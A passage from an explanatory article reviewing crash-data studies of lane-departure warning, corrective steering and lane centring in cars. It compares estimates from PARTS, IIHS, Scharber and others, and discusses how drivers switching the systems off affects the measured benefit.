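| Warning, corrective steering and lane centring | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

Warning alone gave no significant reduction in crashes, but its confidence interval overlaps the one for corrective steering, so the two may work about equally well. Corrective steering is still probably the better option because it does not need the driver to react. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lane Departure Warning, Blind Spot Detection Help Drivers Avoid Trouble* cites an IIHS review of 631 lane-drift crashes in which 34 per cent of the drivers were physically incapacitated.

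All these effects are small next to that of automatic emergency braking, which cut rear-end crashes by 49 per cent in the same study. One reason is that lane assistance can't help in many of the crashes that police record as road departures. Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, examined recordings of everyday driving and found that the driver had already lost control before 22 per cent of road-departure crashes. If the same share applied to the PARTS data, the overall reduction of 5.3 per cent would become a reduction of 6.8 per cent in crashes where the car was still under control, which is still small.

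The angle of the drift may matter more. Ali and colleagues found that ordinary departures clustered between 0 and 2 degrees, while crashes and near-crashes happened at larger angles and lower speeds. At 72 km/h, a car drifting at 4 degrees moves sideways at 1.4 metres per second, almost three times the fastest drift in the European approval test. With the gentle correction described earlier, 0.5 metres per second squared, the car would move nearly two metres further sideways before the drift stopped. Corrective steering may therefore work best on small-angle drifts, which are the least likely to end in a crash.

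The reductions look larger for crashes with injuries, but the differences between injury levels were not statistically significant. A larger effect on injuries would make sense if the systems also make some crashes less severe, for instance by turning the car before it hits a tree, but PARTS could not separate these crashes from those the systems prevented.

PARTS also found no significant difference in effectiveness between cars from model years 2015 to 2019 and those from 2020 to 2023. Only the type of sale clearly affected the results. All three combinations were notably less effective in fleet vehicles, such as hire and company cars, than in privately bought ones. Fleet drivers may know the systems less well or switch them off more often, though the crash data cannot confirm either explanation.

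### Fatal road departures

Scharber's estimate for fatal crashes is much higher. It uses the American national register of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022 and includes only dry or wet roads with a speed limit of at least 40 mph (64 km/h). Cars with warning and corrective steering were 24 per cent less likely than other cars to run off the road in a fatal crash (confidence interval 2 to 42 per cent).

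That interval is very wide. Between 2018 and 2022, an average of 4,889 people a year died in the kind of crash that Scharber studied. If the result applied to all of them, a 24 per cent reduction would save about 1,170 lives a year, but the interval runs from about 100 to about 2,050.

The sample was small because the register does not record whether a car had corrective steering. Scharber looked this up by make, model and year, and had to discard every model on which it was optional, which removed 42 per cent of the cars. Of the 3,509 left, 519 had corrective steering and had run off the road. The raw counts give a reduction of about 18 per cent, which the statistical adjustments raised to 24 per cent. In the much larger PARTS data, the adjustments sharply lowered the estimate.

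Several things could have inflated the figure. The records do not show which cars also had lane centring. Most of the cars with corrective steering also had automatic emergency braking, which might slow a car before it hits something beside the road. Scharber checked for this effect in cars with emergency braking but no corrective steering and found only 4 per cent fewer fatal road departures, though with a very wide margin of error. The choice of control crashes could also have inflated the figure. Women were driving 52 per cent of the control cars with corrective steering but 42 per cent of those without, and in New Zealand women were hit from behind more often than their mileage would suggest. If the same is true in the United States, the method overestimates how much the cars with corrective steering were on the road and so exaggerates the benefit.

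Blind-spot warning could have the opposite effect. It was more common on the cars with corrective steering, and if it helps drivers avoid being hit from behind, the method underestimates how much those cars were driven.

PARTS could not get a stable estimate for deaths alone, and cites research suggesting that the assumptions behind quasi-induced exposure may not hold for fatal crashes. This is a serious concern for Scharber's figure, which depends on the same method. The two results are still compatible, because the PARTS interval for serious or fatal injuries, 0.9 to 21.2 per cent, lies almost entirely within Scharber's.

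Scharber also estimated the effect on fatal crashes between two vehicles, but considered these figures less reliable because either car might have left its lane. Cars with corrective steering had 33 per cent fewer fatal collisions with oncoming traffic (interval 11 to 49 per cent). They had 1 per cent fewer fatal sideswipes with cars travelling the same way (interval from a 47 per cent increase to a 34 per cent reduction).

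### Why earlier estimates were larger

Most earlier American studies found larger effects on road departures than the latest PARTS study did. Three of the results below come from Scharber's review, and the result for warning alone comes from InsuranceNewsNet.

| Cars studied | Function | Relevant crashes | Crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six carmakers | Warning alone | 11% | 21% |
| Toyota, model years 2015–2018 | Corrective steering | 9% | – |
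| General Motors, model years 2017–2021 | Corrective steering | 15% | 22% |
| Eight carmakers, model years 2015–2020 | Corrective steering | 8% | 13%, serious or fatal, not significant |
| Nine carmakers, model years 2015–2023 | Corrective steering | 5.3% | 9.2% |

The row for eight carmakers comes from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022). Its interval of 5 to 12 per cent overlaps the newer study's, so part of the fall from 8 to 5.3 per cent could be due to chance. The newer study also had nearly three times as much data and used the adjustment for recent model years. PARTS introduced that adjustment because newer cars crash less anyway, which would otherwise make the systems look more effective than they are.

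The General Motors study counted only crashes on roads with speed limits above 30 mph (48 km/h), while PARTS included slower roads, where many systems do not work. If a quarter of all road departures happened on slow roads, a 15 per cent reduction on faster roads would amount to about 11 per cent overall. Unlike the General Motors study, PARTS also counted cars that rolled over.

General Motors' systems may work better than the average, since each carmaker chooses its own thresholds and steering forces. A newer study of General Motors cars by the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, which also carried out the earlier one, found that corrective steering reduced single-vehicle road departures with injuries by 14 per cent (UMTRI, 2026). This is less than the earlier 22 per cent, though the two studies may define injury crashes differently.

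The early result for warning alone is the hardest to reconcile with the PARTS figure of 2 per cent. Lane-departure warning was an optional extra in the early study. People who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully, so some of the measured effect may have come from the drivers rather than the warning.

### Systems that drivers switch off

Nearly all these studies record whether a car was built with lane assistance, not whether the system was on when the car crashed. A car therefore counts as having corrective steering even if its owner had switched it off.

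More drivers now leave lane assistance on, so switching it off reduces its overall effect on crashes less than it used to. Around 2016, IIHS researchers checked cars that owners had brought to dealers near Washington, DC, and found some form of lane assistance switched on in 51 per cent. Eight years later, they repeated the check and found it on in 87 per cent of nearly 2,400 cars, according to Carrier Management. Corrective steering was on in 76 per cent, and only the warning was on in another 11 per cent.

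Carmakers had made the systems harder to switch off and less annoying. In the earlier study, drivers could turn off most systems at the push of a button. The exception was the Volvo XC90, which required several steps in a menu, and 86 per cent of its drivers had left the system on, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*. By the later study, just over half the models used a menu. Four of the six carmakers also relied mainly on vibration or let drivers choose it. Use was substantially lower in cars from the two that still relied on sounds and lights. Drivers tend to find sounds more irritating than vibration.

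The 87 per cent probably overstates use across all cars. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025) included only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts. Some others start each trip switched off, as corrective steering did on the 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogue. European systems must come back on at each start, so use may be higher in Europe than in the United States.

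Switched-off systems make the technology look weaker than it is. If a share $u$ of drivers keep a system on, and it prevents a share $e$ of relevant crashes when it is on, the measured effect is

$$E = u \times e$$

Scharber suggests dividing the measured effect by the rate of use to estimate the effect of a system that is switched on. In the first IIHS study, owners had left corrective steering on in 55 per cent of the cars that had it. At that rate, the 5.3 per cent effect that PARTS measured becomes 9.6 per cent, and at the later rate of 76 per cent it becomes 7 per cent. The PARTS crashes date from 2016 to 2023, so the true figure may lie between the two.

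Dividing the overall effect by the share of drivers who leave the system on is accurate only if, without the system, they would crash as often as those who switch it off. Suppose a system prevents 10 per cent of crashes when it is on, but half of all drivers switch it off. If those drivers crash twice as often as the others would without the system, it prevents only 3.3 per cent of crashes overall, and dividing by one half gives 6.7 per cent, which is too low. If they crash half as often, the overall reduction is 6.7 per cent and the division gives 13.3 per cent, which is too high.

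Differences in how often drivers leave the systems on do not fully explain why results vary between carmakers. In the first IIHS study, drivers left corrective steering on in 72 per cent of Chevrolets and 74 per cent of Toyota and Lexus cars. Yet the reduction in road departures was 15 per cent for General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, and 9 per cent for Toyota.

Whether to divide the measured effect by the rate of use depends on the question. A government deciding whether to require corrective steering needs the undivided figure, because it includes drivers who switch the system off. An engineer who wants to know how well the steering works needs the divided figure, which estimates the effect with the system on.

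Counting cars as equipped when they are not can lower a study's estimate of the benefit, as switched-off systems do. Monash University's accident research centre estimated that fitting corrective steering to every light vehicle in Australia would prevent 884 crashes with casualties a year, 76 of them fatal, according to CarExpert's *Australian study says lane keeping aids can save lives*. The centre called this estimate conservative because some of the cars it had counted as equipped did not have the system.

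Other errors make lane assistance look more effective than it is. This can happen when the people who buy it are careful drivers, or when the same package includes other safety equipment. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports a study of Mazda cars in which the benefits grew as the company bundled more functions together. Results for a whole bundle do not show how much of the benefit comes from lane assistance.

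### Older drivers and roads with many lanes

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) analysed the same data differently, by calculating what share of the cars that ran off the road had warning, corrective steering and lane centring. This share was unusually high for drivers aged 65 and over, and on roads with three lanes or with five or more.

The table shows these shares next to those for the control crashes. The numbers in brackets show how each share compares with the average for its column.

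| Group | Cars that ran off the road | Cars hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.5% (1.00) | 14.9% (1.00) |
| Drivers aged 65–74 | 11.6% (1.22) | 16.3% (1.10) |
| Drivers aged 75 and over | 11.9% (1.26) | 16.9% (1.14) |
| Two lanes | 8.8% (0.93) | 14.2% (0.95) |
| Three lanes | 11.4% (1.20) | 16.2% (1.09) |
| Four lanes | 9.7% (1.02) | 14.4% (0.97) |
| Five lanes | 11.5% (1.21) | 14.7% (0.99) |
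| Seven or more lanes | 13.0% (1.37) | 15.8% (1.06) |

Older drivers were more likely to have the systems in both kinds of crash, perhaps because they tend to own newer cars. This difference was larger among cars that ran off the road, which PARTS treats as a possible sign that the systems help older drivers less.

In every row, cars with lane assistance make up a smaller share of road departures than of control crashes, so the figures don't show that the systems harm any group, including older people. They don't show a benefit either, because some of that gap comes from the cars being newer, as in the raw counts described earlier.

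The figures are associations, and several causes could produce the same pattern. The systems might cope less well with the way older people drive. Older drivers might switch them off more often, which the data cannot show. Older people who own such cars might also drive more often at times or in places where running off the road is likely. The analysis did not control for driving habits or for improvements in the systems over the years. The November 2025 study, which did estimate effectiveness, found no significant difference by age.

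The result for the number of lanes is even harder to explain. Roads with many lanes are mostly motorways and other main roads, where lane assistance should work best, and there is no obvious reason why it should do worse on roads with three or five lanes but not four. PARTS calls the finding counterintuitive and recommends more research. To measure an effect, that research would need data on whether the systems were on and how far people drove on each kind of road.

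### Does lane centring add anything?

In the November 2025 study, cars with lane centring did no better than cars with only warning and corrective steering. The two groups' reductions were within 1.5 percentage points of each other, both for all road departures and for those with moderate or worse injuries, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Only the cars with lane centring showed a significant reduction in serious or fatal injuries, but the interval for that reduction starts just above zero, so this is weak evidence of an extra benefit.

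The comparison is also crude, because most drivers use lane centring mainly on motorways, while most single-vehicle road departures happen on two-lane roads. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) analysed motorways and similar roads separately. This IIHS study covered 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013 to 2017 BMWs, some of which combined lane centring with adaptive cruise control. It measured exposure from odometer readings instead of control crashes. The relevant crashes were single-vehicle road departures and same-direction sideswipes, excluding those that involved deliberate lane changes.

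| Cars with lane centring, compared with corrective steering alone | Crashes per mile on motorways | Crashes per mile on slow roads |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue | 25% fewer (44% fewer to no change) | 31% fewer (7 to 49% fewer) |
| BMW | 11% fewer, not significant | No significant difference |

Lane centring probably does not explain the reduction for Nissan cars on motorways, because the reduction was at least as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less. Nissan's lane centring works at those speeds only when the car is following another vehicle, and drivers rarely use it there, so any effect on those roads should have been small. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains the difference.

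Better headlights may explain some of the gap. The gap on motorways was wider in the dark, at 43 per cent, and some Rogues had much better headlights than others, but Cicchino could not tell which cars had them. People who choose the optional system may also drive differently.

Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that lane-centring systems prevent crashes, and that people should think of them as a convenience. The evidence supports this conclusion but does not rule out a benefit, because there were only 69 relevant motorway crashes among Rogues with lane centring, the systems were early designs, and the mileage data did not separate motorways from other roads. Cicchino also cites a University of Michigan comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, which found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorways.

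A system can only prevent crashes while it is on, and drivers often leave lane centring off. In one trial, people with Volvo's Pilot Assist used it for 8 to 20 per cent of their motorway miles on average, depending on the version, and individual drivers ranged from 0.2 to 65 per cent. Owners who used Super Cruise had it on for 40 per cent of the miles where it was available, but it was never used in 28 per cent of cars that had it. Drivers tend to use these systems less in bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road.

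Lane centring could also add risk because, as described earlier, drivers' attention lapses more often when the car steers. According to WhichCar, a study of crash data by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV found that corrective steering significantly reduces crashes, while comfort functions such as adaptive cruise control may make drivers less attentive and increase the risk.

Even a very good lane-centring system could prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, only 6 per cent of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstate motorways. If drivers used lane centring and adaptive cruise control for half their interstate miles, the two systems could prevent at most 3 per cent of all police-reported crashes, and corrective steering and emergency braking already prevent some of those.
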